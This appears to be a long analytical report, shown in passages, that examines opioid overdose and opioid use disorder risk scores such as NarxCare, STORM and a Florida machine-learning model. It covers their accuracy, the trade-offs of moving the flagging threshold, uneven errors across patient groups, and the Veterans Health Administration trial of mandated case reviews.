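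The reconstruction therefore suggests that the advertised 75% is of no use to clinicians in judging their own patients. It is only weak evidence that NarxCare's model is worse than advertised or that the company is hiding something in it. Wang and colleagues' complaint about secrecy is still valid, since outsiders had to infer the make-up of the sample from arithmetic.

Bamboo Health's own test in a second state raises more serious doubts. It covered about 400 people who died between 2017 and 2023 and 32,000 who did not. The original score flagged 63% of those who died (its sensitivity) and 59% of those who survived (a specificity of 41%), so it barely distinguished the two groups. The shift to illegal opioids may explain part of this, and the company notes that the sample was small.

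Bamboo Health's *NarxCare User Manual v2.0* (2024) describes a newer version that did better on the original training data, with a sensitivity of 71% and a specificity of 79%. The stated PPV of 77% again holds only if half the patients in the sample had the outcome. At a prevalence of 1%, it would be about 3%. For the second state, the manual gives a sensitivity of 75% and a specificity of 73%, but that specificity is hard to reconcile with its table of scores. A threshold of 300 would flag 300 of the 400 patients in the table who died (75%), but also 20,000 of the 31,200 who survived, for a specificity of 36%.

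High scores were also much weaker predictors of overdose death in the second state. In the training data, the odds of an overdose death were 182 times as high for people who scored 500 to 599 on the new version as for people who scored below 200. In the second state, the odds were only 4.8 times as high for people who scored 500 or more. There is little independent evidence on the score. McElfresh and colleagues found three public studies of it, on limited groups of patients in Ohio, Indiana and Michigan. These studies found that the score somewhat predicted opioid-related outcomes and was comparable with simpler "red flag" methods.

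### A model tested in a second health system

In *Developing and Validating a Machine Learning Algorithm* (2026), Al Faysal, Lo-Ciganic and colleagues in Florida report fuller results for their model, including the number of people it flagged. They used the records of 182,083 adults, mostly in Florida, who had received an opioid prescription. They excluded people already diagnosed with OUD or another substance use disorder. The model uses three months of a patient's records to predict a first OUD diagnosis in the next three months.

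On patients whose records had played no part in building it, the model had a C-statistic of 0.879. The researchers flagged roughly the top tenth of scores, 6,696 of 60,694 patients. That group contained 218 of the 323 people who received a diagnosis, or about 68%. The PPV was 3.26%, so a clinic would have to assess about 31 flagged patients to find one new case. (The paper also gives a rate of 9.51% for the top tenth, which its own counts don't support.)

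This model caught a far larger share of cases than Epic's score, but a smaller share of its flags were correct. It is hard to judge from this which model is better, because the Florida researchers flagged about 11% of patients and Epic flagged 0.4%. The Florida researchers also looked only three months ahead, so fewer patients had time to receive a diagnosis.

The researchers then applied the model, without retraining it, to 129,215 patients at UPMC, a health system based in Pittsburgh. The C-statistic fell to 0.756, which means the model ranked a patient without a diagnosis above one with a diagnosis in about 24% of pairs, compared with about 12% in the Florida data. The PPV for the top tenth fell to 2.52%, or about one case for every 40 flags. The UPMC patients were older and much less diverse, and the two systems' doctors may well have recorded OUD differently.

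Al Faysal and colleagues call this good performance, and the flagged group still had more than four times the average risk. But a health system should expect the second figure rather than the first when it installs a model built elsewhere.

The loss isn't always so large. *Development and evaluation of machine learning algorithms*, by Benitez-Aurioles, Ramirez Medina and colleagues, describes a regression model that predicted opioid-related deaths among more than a million UK patients newly prescribed an opioid for non-cancer pain. The model had a C-statistic of 0.843 at first and 0.818 in a separate group of 337,015 patients. The outcome came from death certificates, which probably vary less between clinics than OUD diagnoses do.

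### Models compared with Medicare's rules

Even a model with many false alarms may be an improvement on what health systems and insurers already use. Medicare, the US public insurance program mainly for people aged 65 and over, identifies risky opioid use with three rules:

- a dose above 120 morphine milligram equivalents a day for at least 90 days in a row
- at least four prescribers and at least four pharmacies
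- an opioid and a benzodiazepine (a type of sedative) together for at least 30 days

*Evaluation of Machine-Learning Algorithms for Predicting Opioid Overdose Risk Among Medicare Beneficiaries* (Lo-Ciganic, Huang and colleagues, 2019) compared these rules with a neural network on the same patients, using insurance claims from 2011 to 2015. Of the 166,580 patients followed for a year, 297 had an overdose that led to hospital or emergency treatment.

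| | Patients flagged | Overdoses caught | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare's rules | 9,281 (5.6%) | 87 of 297 (29%) | 0.9% |
| Neural network, high-risk group | 15,186 (9.1%) | 269 of 297 (91%) | 1.8% |

The rules missed about 70% of the patients who overdosed. They are based only on prescriptions, so a man who takes a moderate dose from one doctor and drinks heavily would meet none of them. The models could also use his medical history. In a second model that performed about as well as the neural network, a past diagnosis of alcohol or drug use disorder was among the strongest predictors, along with opioid dose, age and disability.

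The neural network had an advantage in this comparison because it flagged over 60% more people than the rules did, but that probably doesn't explain most of the difference. In a separate three-month analysis, the network's top 5% of patients, a slightly smaller share than the rules flagged, included 56 of 91 overdoses (62%). Medicare designed the rules partly to find unsafe prescribing patterns, which can deserve attention whether or not the patient overdoses.

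Al Faysal and colleagues' 68% isn't directly comparable with the rules' 29%, because their model predicted OUD diagnoses in other patients over a shorter period. The 2019 study tested the models against the rules directly, but the team was evaluating its own models on data that are now more than a decade old. The margin may not be the same today, when illegal fentanyl causes many more of the deaths.

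Nearly all the patients flagged by either method were false positives. More than 98% of those in the network's high-risk group and 99% of those who met the rules had no recorded overdose that year.

The live alert at the University of Florida's clinics, from an overlapping team, predicts overdose within only three months, so the patients it flags are even less likely to overdose in the period it covers. Hong, Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *Protocol for a Single-Arm Pilot Clinical Trial*, expect about one in 333 flagged patients to overdose in that time, compared with one in 2,600 patients overall. They also expect the alert to appear for about one in 50 patients with a past opioid prescription. If these figures all describe the same population, the alert would flag only about 16% of the patients who overdose.

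### Moving the threshold

A health system dissatisfied with these results can change the threshold without changing the model. Lowering the threshold catches more cases but also produces more false alarms. The figures below, derived from the counts that Bamboo Health published for its training data, show how large this trade-off can be for the original NarxCare score.

| Flag everyone who scores at least | Share of deaths caught | Share of survivors flagged | PPV in this sample |
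|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 79% | 63% | 1.2% |
| 300 | 47% | 14% | 3.3% |
| 400 | 29% | 5% | 5.6% |
| 500 | 16% | 2% | 8.1% |
| 600 | 7% | 0.6% | 11.0% |

At a threshold of 200, the tool flags nearly two-thirds of the people who survived. At 600, it flags very few of them but misses 93% of those who died. The PPVs would be even lower in a population where fewer than one person in 100 died of an overdose. If one in 1,000 people who take controlled drugs died of an overdose, the PPV at 600 would be about 1.2%.

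Filter suggests that Epic could improve its score by tolerating fewer false positives. With the present model, that would mean raising the threshold, and the model already misses 92% of events at the current one. Lowering the threshold would produce more false alarms. If scores follow bell curves in both patients who have events and those who don't, a threshold that flagged one in ten event-free patients would catch about half of the events. In the three health systems, that would mean about 1,170 correct flags and 70,000 false alarms, for a PPV of 1.6%. Reducing both missed events and false alarms would require a model that separates the two groups better.

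Lowering the threshold also brings less benefit the lower it gets. In the Florida data, the top 1% of scores included 52 of the 323 new OUD diagnoses, and the top 10% included 218. Flagging the next 10% would have added only 47 more, because 0.67% of those patients were diagnosed.

Choosing a threshold therefore means deciding how many false alarms one caught case is worth. Al Faysal and colleagues used a measure called net benefit, which makes that decision explicit. It is the number of correct flags minus the number of false alarms, with each false alarm given a weight that depends on the threshold. Their highest-risk tenth of patients began at an estimated risk of 0.9%, so each false alarm counts as 0.009 ÷ 0.991, or about 1/110, of a case. The 6,478 false alarms then count as 59 cases, and subtracting those from the 218 correct flags leaves 159. Across all 60,694 patients, that is a net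 benefit of 2.6 cases per 1,000.

A weight of 1/110 may suit a flag that leads to an extra conversation or an offer of naloxone, but it would be far too low if doctors responded by stopping patients' pain medicine. If a false alarm counts for more than about a thirtieth of a caught case, flagging the top tenth does worse on this measure than flagging nobody. At UPMC, 8.15% of patients in the top 1% of scores received a diagnosis, so flagging only that group would do better than flagging nobody as long as a false alarm counted for less than about an eleventh of a caught case. But that stricter threshold would miss about 86% of the patients who developed OUD.

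## Do the errors fall more heavily on some patients than others?

Researchers have found that errors fall unevenly across patients in three scoring systems, though the groups affected differ by system. NarxCare's opioid score often rates people in severe pain as risky when an interview does not indicate risk. Black and White veterans with the same STORM score go on to have different outcomes. The Florida model that predicts opioid use disorder (OUD) misses a larger share of cases among older patients than among young adults.

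### How illness can look like misuse

A patient with cancer may get opioids from an oncologist, a surgeon and a palliative care doctor within a month. In a prescription database, this looks much like someone going from doctor to doctor to collect tablets. Buonora and colleagues (2023), excerpted in Drug Policy Facts' *Concerns Regarding Unregulated Clinical Decision Support Software*, cite a study in which one in five patients who met a common definition of "doctor-and-pharmacy shopping" had cancer.

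The sample NarxCare patient has a score of 632. Half of the 63 points behind the first two digits come from the ranks for prescribers, pharmacies and overlapping prescriptions, and the other half come from the dose. Repeated surgery can raise all three ranks, because each operation may bring a short prescription from a different surgeon or hospital.

Jennifer Oliva's *Dosing Discrimination* (2022), a law review article, lists other innocent reasons for having several prescribers or pharmacies. A patient may move for a new job, as military families often do, or their doctor may retire, or the local pharmacy may close. A high score can also lead to a higher one, because a patient whose doctor drops them over their score has to find another prescriber, which raises the score further.

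Oliva also argues that NarxCare penalises patients who pay cash or travel a long way for care, which would disadvantage uninsured and rural people. The evidence is mixed. She cites a 2017 presentation on the company's model that listed cash payment as one of four factors strongly associated with overdose death. Bamboo Health now says that its analytics do not use payment method, insurance status, race or ethnicity. The published inputs do not include distance either, and Oliva acknowledges that the company has not explained how it uses distance.

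### Narx Scores compared with an interview

Cochran, Brown and colleagues (2021), in *Validation and threshold identification of a prescription drug monitoring program clinical opioid risk metric*, compared the opioid score with the Alcohol, Smoking and Substance Involvement Screening Test, a structured World Health Organization interview about drug use. They recruited adults picking up opioid prescriptions at 19 pharmacies of a national chain and assessed each once. The score's C-statistic was 0.70, which they call fair.

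| | Interview: low risk | Interview: moderate or high risk |
|---|---|---|
| Narx Score: low risk | 37% | 13.4% |
| Narx Score: moderate or high risk | 17.2% | About 32% |

Nearly a third of the people whom the interview rated low-risk had a raised Narx Score. The score also missed about 29% of those whom the interview rated moderate- or high-risk, a figure calculated by subtraction.

The people with false positives were in worse health than the rest. Their odds of reporting a disability were 3.2 times as high, and they had more severe pain that interfered more with their lives. Buonora and colleagues also report that false positives were more common among people who were widowed, retired or on leave from work. The people the score missed were more likely to have a history of overdose or to use other substances, details that a database of dispensed medicines mostly lacks.

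Cochran and colleagues nevertheless recommend the score as a first screen and give its accuracy as 86.5%. They count false positives as successes because, they reason, people with unmanaged pain also need attention. If false positives are counted as errors, the score and the interview agreed on about 69% of people. The argument would be reasonable if a pharmacist who saw a high score asked about pain, but the score appears in a report about controlled drugs, and many readers will think of misuse first.

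The interview is an imperfect standard because some people conceal their drug use, so a few of the false positives may have been correct. But Oliva objects that the study left out people taking buprenorphine and people who did not speak English, and that its participants had average health and average or controlled pain. If so, false positives could be more common among the patients with complex chronic pain who most need an accurate score.

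### People whose risk the records miss

Patients who get little care have the opposite problem. If a man has no regular doctor and nobody has diagnosed his depression and heavy drinking, a model that relies on diagnosis codes will treat him as healthy. Al Faysal and colleagues followed standard practice when they built the Florida model and treated a missing diagnosis as no diagnosis. The number of outpatient visits was among the model's strongest predictors, and more visits meant a higher estimated risk. Two people with the same drug problem can get different scores because one sees doctors more often.

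A fairness check can easily miss this because it usually relies on the same records. Suppose 100 people in a poorly served group have OUD and a tool flags 30 of them. Doctors later diagnose 40 of the 100, including 25 of the 30 who were flagged. A check based on those diagnoses would find that the tool missed 15 of 40 cases (38%), when it actually missed 70 of 100 (70%).

### Veterans with the same STORM score

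A score is equally calibrated across groups if patients with the same score have the same chance of the outcome, whatever their group. *Differences in adverse outcomes across race and ethnicity among Veterans* (2023) tested this for STORM. The researchers followed 84,473 veterans who had opioid prescriptions between April 2018 and March 2019 and whose estimated risk was between 4.2% and 6.1%, the top 5% to 10% of scores in the data used to develop the model. They left out veterans with higher scores because case reviews might have changed their outcomes.

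The sample was 65% White, 20% Black and 8% Hispanic, according to The Incidental Economist's *VHA's Risk Prediction Model*, an account by the research centre that carried out the study. Among patients with similar scores, Black veterans were less likely than White veterans to have a recorded overdose or suicide-related event over the next six months. Black, Hispanic and Asian veterans were also less likely to die.

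The difference in deaths is harder to interpret than the difference in events because the study counted deaths from any cause, and many older veterans die of illnesses that STORM was not designed to predict. Age explained some of the difference in deaths. Among veterans under 65, only Hispanic veterans had significantly lower odds of death than White veterans.

Recorded events are closer to what STORM predicts, but the study could count only events in the Veterans Health Administration's own data. White veterans are more likely than others to get care elsewhere, so the true gap in events may be larger than the recorded gap.

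One possible explanation is that the two groups reach the same score for different reasons. Before the study, White veterans had more overdoses and suicide-related events than Black veterans, while Black veterans used emergency departments most. STORM raises the score for all of these. If a Black veteran goes to an emergency department because it is the easiest place to get care, the visit may be a weaker sign of overdose risk than its weight in the model implies.

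If the same pattern holds around the threshold for case reviews, some Black veterans just above it will get a review while some White veterans just below it, who are at higher actual risk, will not. This disadvantages the White veterans if a review brings help, and the Black veterans if it brings suspicion or a lower dose.

The Veterans Health Administration had already found signs that STORM performed unevenly. *Eliminating Algorithmic Racial Bias in Clinical Decision Support Algorithms* (List, Palevsky and colleagues, 2023) describes a check that used the 2014 records of 4.2 million enrolled patients to predict their outcomes in 2015. The balance of false alarms and missed cases differed by race and ethnicity, even though STORM uses neither race nor ethnicity as an input. The data lacked some of the live model's variables, and some groups were too small for reliable results, so the team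 moved on to newer records.

### Missed cases in the Florida model

Al Faysal and colleagues tested a different kind of fairness by comparing error rates between groups. They looked at the false negative rate, which is the share of cases the tool misses, and the false positive rate, which is the share of patients without the outcome who get a flag. For each, they divided one group's rate by another's, so a ratio of 1 means the rates are equal, and they accepted anything from 0.80 to 1.25.

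When roughly the top tenth of scores were flagged, the false negative rate for Black patients was 1.23 times the rate for White patients, just inside the accepted range. The false positive rates were nearly equal, with a ratio of 1.03. The ratios between the sexes for both error rates were also within the range.

The model failed the test for age because its false negative rate for patients aged 18 to 34 was only 0.74 times the rate for those aged 65 and over. The paper reports this in its results section, but its abstract calls the false negative rates acceptable across race, age and sex. The model gives older patients lower risk estimates, which is right on average. As a result, an older patient who develops OUD needs more warning signs to reach the threshold. Younger adults also had fewer missed cases at UPMC in Pittsburgh, where the researchers tested the model on outside data.

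The figure for race is imprecise because only 323 patients in the Florida test received a diagnosis. The published counts imply that the model missed about 25 of 66 Black patients with a diagnosis (38%) and about 31% of White patients. At the White patients' rate, it would have missed about 20 of the 66, a difference of roughly five people. The true ratio of Black to White miss rates could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.9 to 1.8, so the result is compatible with both equal performance and a serious disparity. Error rates were similar by race at UPMC, but only 8% of the patients there were Black.

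### Why the two kinds of fairness conflict

A health system might reasonably want both equal calibration and equal false negative rates across groups, but it usually can't have both with a single threshold when the outcome is more common in one group than another. In the invented example below, there are two groups of 1,000 patients, and each patient scores either 10% or 1%. The score is perfectly calibrated in both groups, so exactly 10% of the patients who score 10% have the outcome, and exactly 1% of those who score 1% do. The tool flags every patient who scores 10%.

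| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients at 10% risk (flagged) | 500 | 100 |
| Patients at 1% risk (not flagged) | 500 | 900 |
| Cases among flagged patients | 50 | 10 |
| Cases among unflagged patients | 5 | 9 |
| False negative rate | 5 of 55 (9%) | 9 of 19 (47%) |

The tool misses nearly half of the cases in group B, even though nothing is wrong with the score, because there are almost as many cases among the 900 people at low risk as among the 100 at higher risk.

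To miss only about 10% of cases in B, the health system would also have to flag roughly 700 of B's 900 low-risk patients. It could add points to their scores, but the scores would overstate their risk. It could instead use a lower threshold for B, but only about 2% of flagged patients in B would have the outcome, compared with 10% in A. It could also make the miss rates equal by removing flags from 210 of the high-risk patients in A, which would miss 21 more cases without helping anyone in B.

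The conflict disappears if the groups have the same spread of risk or if the score predicts perfectly. Neither is likely for opioid harm. Al Faysal and colleagues suggest separate thresholds and separate calibration for each group as possible remedies, but the two remedies serve different aims.

Which aim matters more depends on what follows a flag. If a flag leads to an offer of naloxone, the people in group B whom the tool misses have stronger grounds for complaint. If it leads doctors to stop pain medicine, people in group A have stronger grounds, because the tool flags 48% of those in A who would have come to no harm, compared with 9% in B.

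Neither measure shows whether a flagged patient would benefit from a lower dose. Oliva describes a 2021 study in which the economist Angela Kilby built her own OUD model from insurance claims and examined what happened when changes in state monitoring laws reduced prescribing. Patients with high scores, many of them in complex chronic pain, benefited no more from the reduction than other patients did. Kilby regards this as a separate source of unfairness, since a model can predict harm accurately and still lead to cuts for patients who will not benefit from them. Oliva applies the finding to NarxCare, which Kilby did not test.

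### Criminal records and trauma histories

Oliva states as fact that the scores NarxCare produces for several states include patients' criminal and sexual trauma histories, but the two sources she cites support only a narrower claim. Both report that some states add criminal justice information to their prescription databases, and one source, a 2019 presentation, lists seven states that include criminal justice and child welfare histories. A database can contain convictions that the scoring formula doesn't use, and neither source, as she describes it, mentions sexual trauma. If the scores did include these histories, Black patients would be likely to score higher because police arrest them more often, and women because they more often report sexual trauma.

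The claim that NarxCare uses criminal records or sexual assault histories is unlikely to be true. Bamboo Health denies that NarxCare has ever held either, and every input the company has published comes from prescription records. But its promotional wording did invite the inference. In addition to the marketing line that WIRED quoted, Buonora and colleagues found state user manuals from as late as May 2020 which said that the platform could and would take in data from outside the prescription databases. The company's former parent group also sold criminal justice software, a business that Bamboo Health says was sold in 2021. In 2022 the California Society of Addiction Medicine asked the state's Department of Justice, in a letter titled *Appriss NarxCare/Bamboo Health PMP Clearinghouse Implementation in California*, whether the company would have access to any criminal justice data.

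Other tools do use information about trauma, as the Opioid Risk Tool does with childhood sexual abuse and STORM with post-traumatic stress disorder.

At least one research model has used criminal records to predict overdose. Lo-Ciganic, Donohue and colleagues (2021), in *Integrating human services and criminal justice data with claims data*, studied 237,259 enrollees in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, in Medicaid, the public insurance program for people on low incomes. They predicted overdose in the following month, first from insurance claims alone and then with jail releases, criminal charges, homelessness services and child welfare records added. The added records raised the C-statistic from 0.871 to 0.885. At the threshold that best balanced missed cases and false alarms, they reduced the number of people who had to be assessed to find one overdose from 435 to 389.

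That is a small gain for such sensitive data. It may still justify using the data if the only purpose is to get naloxone to people leaving jail, whose risk of overdose is particularly high. Using the data in a score that a pharmacist consults before filling a prescription would be much harder to justify, since a patient could lose pain treatment partly because of where the police make arrests.

### Bias without a score

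Doctors also treat patients unequally when they have no risk score to consult. Oliva cites an emergency department study in which 74% of White patients and 57% of Black patients received pain medicine, although their charts recorded similar pain. Among children with appendicitis, 34% of White patients and 12% of Black patients received an opioid. In another study, half of the medical students and residents surveyed believed at least one false claim about biological differences between Black and White people, such as that Black people have thicker skin.

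These findings weaken any argument that depends on clinicians judging fairly without flags. They don't show that flags make decisions fairer, because the studies measured pain treatment and didn't compare doctors who had a score with those who didn't. A low score might reassure a doctor who would otherwise have refused a Black patient opioids, while a high score might confirm a suspicion the doctor already had.

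Past bias also affects the scores, and can raise or lower them. If doctors prescribe lower doses to Black patients, the dose component of their Narx Scores will tend to be lower. If doctors are also quicker to stop treating Black patients, those patients will have more prescribers on record, which raises the score. Oliva expects inflated scores for Black patients, but she infers this from the inputs and has no measurements of NarxCare's errors by race.

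## What happened when the Veterans Health Administration required reviews of flagged patients?

In March 2018 the Veterans Health Administration (VHA) ordered its medical centres to review the care of every patient whom STORM, its risk dashboard, rated at very high risk. In 2019 it extended the order to more patients, starting at randomly chosen centres so that researchers could measure the effect. The extension did not detectably change how often patients had a recorded overdose, suicide-related event or accident. Fewer flagged patients seem to have died, but that result depends on statistical adjustment. A separate analysis found more deaths among patients with a new diagnosis of opioid use disorder (OUD).

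### What the mandate required

"Very high risk" at first meant a predicted risk above 16.56%, or about a one-in-six chance of an overdose or suicide-related event within a year. This threshold covered the top 1% of scores nationally. The extension lowered it to 6.09%, about one in 16, to cover the top 5%. The invented veteran with back pain, at 3.5%, would be below both thresholds, but a previous overdose would put him at 33%, above both. The trial studied patients between the two thresholds, such as someone at 8%, who became "very high risk" when the threshold moved.

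According to AHRQ, each case review team had to include a facility lead and either someone from the facility's addiction program or a mental health clinician. It could also call in specialists in pain, pharmacy, primary care or suicide prevention. The team checked STORM, the patient's chart and sometimes the state's prescription database, then decided whether the patient needed anything more, such as naloxone or a referral to a pain specialist. It changed the treatment or sent recommendations to the patient's clinicians, and recorded the review in a standard note. In VHA's *National Pain Newsletter* (2018), the pharmacist Robert Sproul reminded staff that STORM was only one part of a full assessment.

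The order left much for each centre to decide. *Orlando Veterans Affairs Stratification Tool for Opioid Risk Mitigation (STORM)* (Hundley, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes 17 patients whom a pharmacist-led team in Florida reviewed between January and September 2018. A year later, among the 13 patients still alive, the average daily dose had fallen 91%, from 82 to 7.5 morphine milligram equivalents. Benzodiazepine use had halved, and three more patients were taking medication for a substance use disorder. The researchers excluded the other four patients, who had died within the year of causes unrelated to opioids.

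The Orlando figures show how much could change after a review, but without a comparison group they can't show whether the reviews caused the dose cuts or had anything to do with the deaths. In the newsletter that announced the mandate, the physician Heidi Klingbeil advised colleagues to start reducing a dose when the patient felt ready, to cut it by 5% to 20% at a time, and to skip a month if needed. A 91% drop in a year would require cuts of about 18% every month, with no months skipped.

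### How the trial worked

VHA introduced the wider mandate using a stepped-wedge design, in which every centre eventually gets the new policy but chance decides when. *Effect of a Predictive Analytics-Targeted Program in Patients on Opioids* (Strombotne, Legler and colleagues, 2022) reports the main results from all 140 medical centres. The table shows whose care each group of centres had to review.

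| Centres | April 2018 to February 2019 | February to August 2019 | From August 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 70 | Top 1% of scores | Top 5% | Top 5% |
| Other 70 | Top 1% | Top 1% | Top 5% |

Between February and August 2019, a patient at 8% risk was due a review at the first 70 centres but not at the others. The centres that went first were chosen at random, so a difference between the two groups in those months is good evidence of an effect. The researchers also compared each centre with itself before and after the change. That comparison is also affected by anything else that changed over time, such as the illegal drug supply or a bad flu season, so the analysis has to adjust for the month.

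The trial included 44,042 patients who had opioid prescriptions and risk scores between the top 1% and the top 5%. The control group was the 32,197 who entered that range while their centre had to review only the top 1%. The other 11,845 entered it under the wider mandate. The researchers followed each patient for up to 127 days and stopped collecting data in March 2020, when the pandemic began to disrupt care. They left out patients in the top 1%, who were due a review throughout, so the trial did not test whether reviews help the patients at highest risk.

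The trial also doesn't test the score on its own. Clinicians at every centre could use STORM from the start, and it displayed risk estimates for control patients too. The mandate added the label "very high risk" and a required review. VHA would have needed some centres without the dashboard to find out whether the score itself helps. It would also have needed some centres to review patients chosen another way, perhaps by a simple rule about dose, to find out whether STORM picks the right people.

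Chinman, Gellad and colleagues (2019), in *Protocol for evaluating the nationwide implementation of the VA Stratification Tool*, say the threshold was to change "behind the scenes", without the centres knowing, but staff would almost certainly have noticed the longer lists. Strombotne and colleagues report that the larger caseload strained clinicians at many centres and prompted efforts to streamline the reviews. Centres that expanded later may have learned from the others and begun reviewing more patients before they had to, which would make the mandate's effect look smaller than it was.

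### More reviews, but no fewer recorded harms

The share of patients with a documented case review rose from 4.2% in the control group to 29.8% under the wider mandate. Even so, about seven in ten patients who were due a review under that mandate had none on record within four months.

Patients under the mandate also received an average of 2.99 of ten recommended precautions, compared with 2.65 in the control group. The precautions included naloxone, a drug screen, a suicide safety plan and addiction treatment. After adjustment, the difference was half a precaution per patient.

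The primary outcome, the one by which the researchers had planned to judge the mandate, was a set of nine serious adverse events:

- opioid overdose
- sedative overdose
- acetaminophen (paracetamol) overdose
- overdose of another drug
- suicide-related events
- opioid detoxification
- motor vehicle accidents
- accidental falls
- other accidents

About 12% of patients in each group had at least one of these events. The adjusted odds ratio, which compares the odds of an event with and without the mandate, was 0.995, where 1 means no difference. Its 95% confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, was 0.88 to 1.13.

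More than half of the patients with an event had a fall, which STORM was not designed to predict and which a case review might not prevent within four months. Opioid overdose is closer to the mandate's purpose, but only about 1% of patients in each group had a recorded overdose. The adjusted odds ratio for overdose was 1.18, with a confidence interval from 0.81 to 1.73. The trial was too small to rule out either a reduction in overdoses of about a fifth or an increase of nearly three-quarters.

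The researchers also suggest that a benefit might have been hidden by more events being recorded after a review. They could count an event only if it appeared in VHA's records, and a patient who visits the clinic more often afterward has more chances to mention a fall or an overdose. This is a real problem with such data, but the extra recording would have had to cancel out the benefit almost exactly to produce the overall odds ratio of 0.995.

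### Did the mandate reduce deaths?

The adjusted odds of death from any cause were 22% lower under the wider mandate (odds ratio 0.78, 95% confidence interval 0.65 to 0.94). The raw death rates were similar, at 6.7% in the control group (2,145 deaths) and 6.9% in the mandate group (820 deaths).

On the trial's first day, everyone already in the risk range entered the control group, including people who had been stable for years. Patients joined the mandate group from February 2019 onwards, many probably because their score had just risen or they had just started an opioid. These patients may have recently left hospital and be more likely to die soon. There is therefore good reason to adjust for month of entry, which removes much of this imbalance.

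Still, the benefit appears only after statistical adjustment. The two groups were similar in age, predicted risk and most illnesses, although 34% of control patients and 28% of mandate patients had a diagnosis of alcohol abuse. The adjustments for month and centre therefore probably account for most of the change from slightly more deaths in the mandate group to clearly fewer. The result was in the same direction when the researchers left out some months, which is reassuring.

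The original plan also did not include death as an outcome. The trial's registration, ISRCTN's *Evaluation of a Veterans Health Administration tool and policy* (2017), lists adverse events as the primary outcome and case reviews and precautions as secondary ones. Strombotne and colleagues added mortality after the trial had started and call it exploratory. They had a sensible reason, since VHA's data capture every death but only some of the falls and overdoses, and they say they added no other outcomes. But researchers who add an outcome late can choose one because it looks good, so a late outcome is weaker evidence than a planned one.

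Chance alone probably doesn't explain the difference in deaths, but the possibility isn't negligible. Judging by the confidence interval, a difference this large would appear less than once in 100 trials if the mandate had no effect on deaths. But the researchers tested 11 measures of harm (the nine events, any event, and death), so the probability of at least one result this striking by chance is up to about 8%.

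The size of the effect is harder to accept. Strombotne and colleagues compare it with that of common heart medicines, yet most patients under the mandate never had a documented review. At the control group's death rate, a 22% cut in the odds of death would mean about 1.4 fewer deaths per 100 patients. The mandate produced about 26 extra reviews per 100 patients, and at the same death rate only about 1.7 of those 26 people would have died without a review. If the whole benefit came from the extra reviews, they must have prevented about four in five of those deaths, or about a quarter at the weakest end of the confidence interval.

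The estimate could still be right if teams reviewed the patients in most danger first, or if clinicians took more care with patients because they were labeled "very high risk", even without a formal review. The researchers also suggest that the mandate may have kept patients in contact with VHA or changed how doctors prescribed. If none of these things happened, the true effect is probably much smaller than 22%.

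Most of the deaths were probably not overdoses, because deaths far outnumbered recorded opioid overdoses, even counting those that patients survived. That count may miss some people who died of an overdose at home. The patients were very ill. Nearly a quarter had at least eight of the 28 conditions the researchers tracked, and more than 6% had cancer that had spread. If the mandate did save lives, it may have done so by getting sick people seen sooner rather than by making their opioids safer.

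### Two further analyses with opposite results

Researchers later used the same trial to study particular groups of patients. *Impact of Mandated Case Review Policy on Opioid Discontinuation and Mortality* (Li, Barr and colleagues, 2023) examined those on long-term opioid therapy, of whom 29.1% stopped opioids and 9.5% died during the study. The mandate lowered the risk of stopping by 11.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 7.0 to 15.3) and the risk of death by 3.3 points (1.0 to 5.6).

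Discontinuation fell by 11.2 points, whereas many critics of risk flags would have expected closer scrutiny to make doctors stop prescribing. Death also ends a prescription, so the 3.3-point fall in deaths could explain part of this drop, but not all of it.

Auty, Barr and Frakt (2023), in *Effect of a Veterans Health Administration mandate to case review patients*, found that patients newly diagnosed with opioid use disorder during the trial had 74% higher odds of dying within 90 days if the centre that diagnosed them was under the wider mandate. A further analysis was limited to patients who had an opioid prescription in the 90 days before the diagnosis and none in the 90 days after. The odds ratio in that group was 5.87.

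| | Li and colleagues | Auty and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 10,685 on long-term opioid therapy, in the top 1% to 5% of risk | 28,251 with a new OUD diagnosis |
| What put a patient under the mandate | Their own score, at a centre reviewing the top 5% | Diagnosis at a centre reviewing the top 5% |
| Share who died | 9.5% | 1.4% within 90 days |
| Deaths under the mandate | 3.3 percentage points lower | Odds 1.74 times as high (1.06 to 2.87) |
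| Opioids stopped | 11.2 percentage points less often | Odds of death 5.87 times as high (1.85 to 18.58) in patients whose prescriptions stopped |

The absolute difference in deaths was larger in Li and colleagues' study, at 33 per 1,000 patients. In Auty and colleagues' study, it was roughly nine per 1,000 if the raw death rates followed the adjusted odds, with about 1.1% of patients dying without the wider mandate and 2.0% with it. Li and colleagues' patients were also part of the main trial, so the lower death rate among them does not independently confirm the main result.

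### Can both results be right?

Both findings can be true because the patients were so different. Li and colleagues' patients were 61 years old on average and died far more often, presumably of illness in most cases. Overdose probably causes a larger share of deaths among people with a new diagnosis of opioid use disorder.

A review could also lead to different decisions in the two groups. A doctor nervous about a long-standing prescription might continue it once a review team has agreed in writing. The same team might tell the doctor of a patient newly diagnosed with OUD to stop the opioid. If nobody then starts the patient on buprenorphine or methadone, the patient may turn to illegal fentanyl. In *Case Review was Associated with Increased Mortality Among Patients Prescribed Opioids*, the physician Darius Rastegar likewise suggests that rapid tapering, or too few resources for people with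 new diagnoses, could explain the extra deaths.

The figure of 5.87 appears to support this account, but it doesn't mean that stopping opioids made patients nearly six times as likely to die. Auty and colleagues divided the patients by whether their prescriptions continued, then compared deaths with and without the mandate within each group. They decided on this analysis after the fact, and the very wide interval suggests that it rests on few deaths.

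Some patients may be in the group because they died, since someone who dies a week after diagnosis can't collect another prescription. Others may have switched from a painkiller to buprenorphine, as the guidelines recommend. The 90 days are counted from the diagnosis, not from a case review, so the timing can't show that a review led any doctor to stop prescribing. Evidence from outside the trial is also mixed. Stanford's *What Happens When Patients Lose Their Long-Term Opioid Treatment?* describes a study in which patients who lost their opioids because a prescriber left the workforce had more mental health crises but no significant rise in deaths.

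Many of Auty and colleagues' patients may also never have been due a review. The mandate covered people who had an opioid prescription and a high enough score, but the analysis counted everyone a centre diagnosed with OUD after it expanded its reviews. Someone who used only heroin and had no prescription would count as a mandate patient. If the reviews caused the harm, it fell on the patients who were due one, so their odds of death must have risen by more than 74%. Alternatively, the extra work may have taken staff time away from other patients with OUD. That would fit the reports of strain, but nobody has tested it.

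### Selection after randomisation

Random assignment makes two groups comparable at the moment of assignment. If researchers then study only the people diagnosed afterwards, and the policy affects who is diagnosed, the groups may no longer be comparable.

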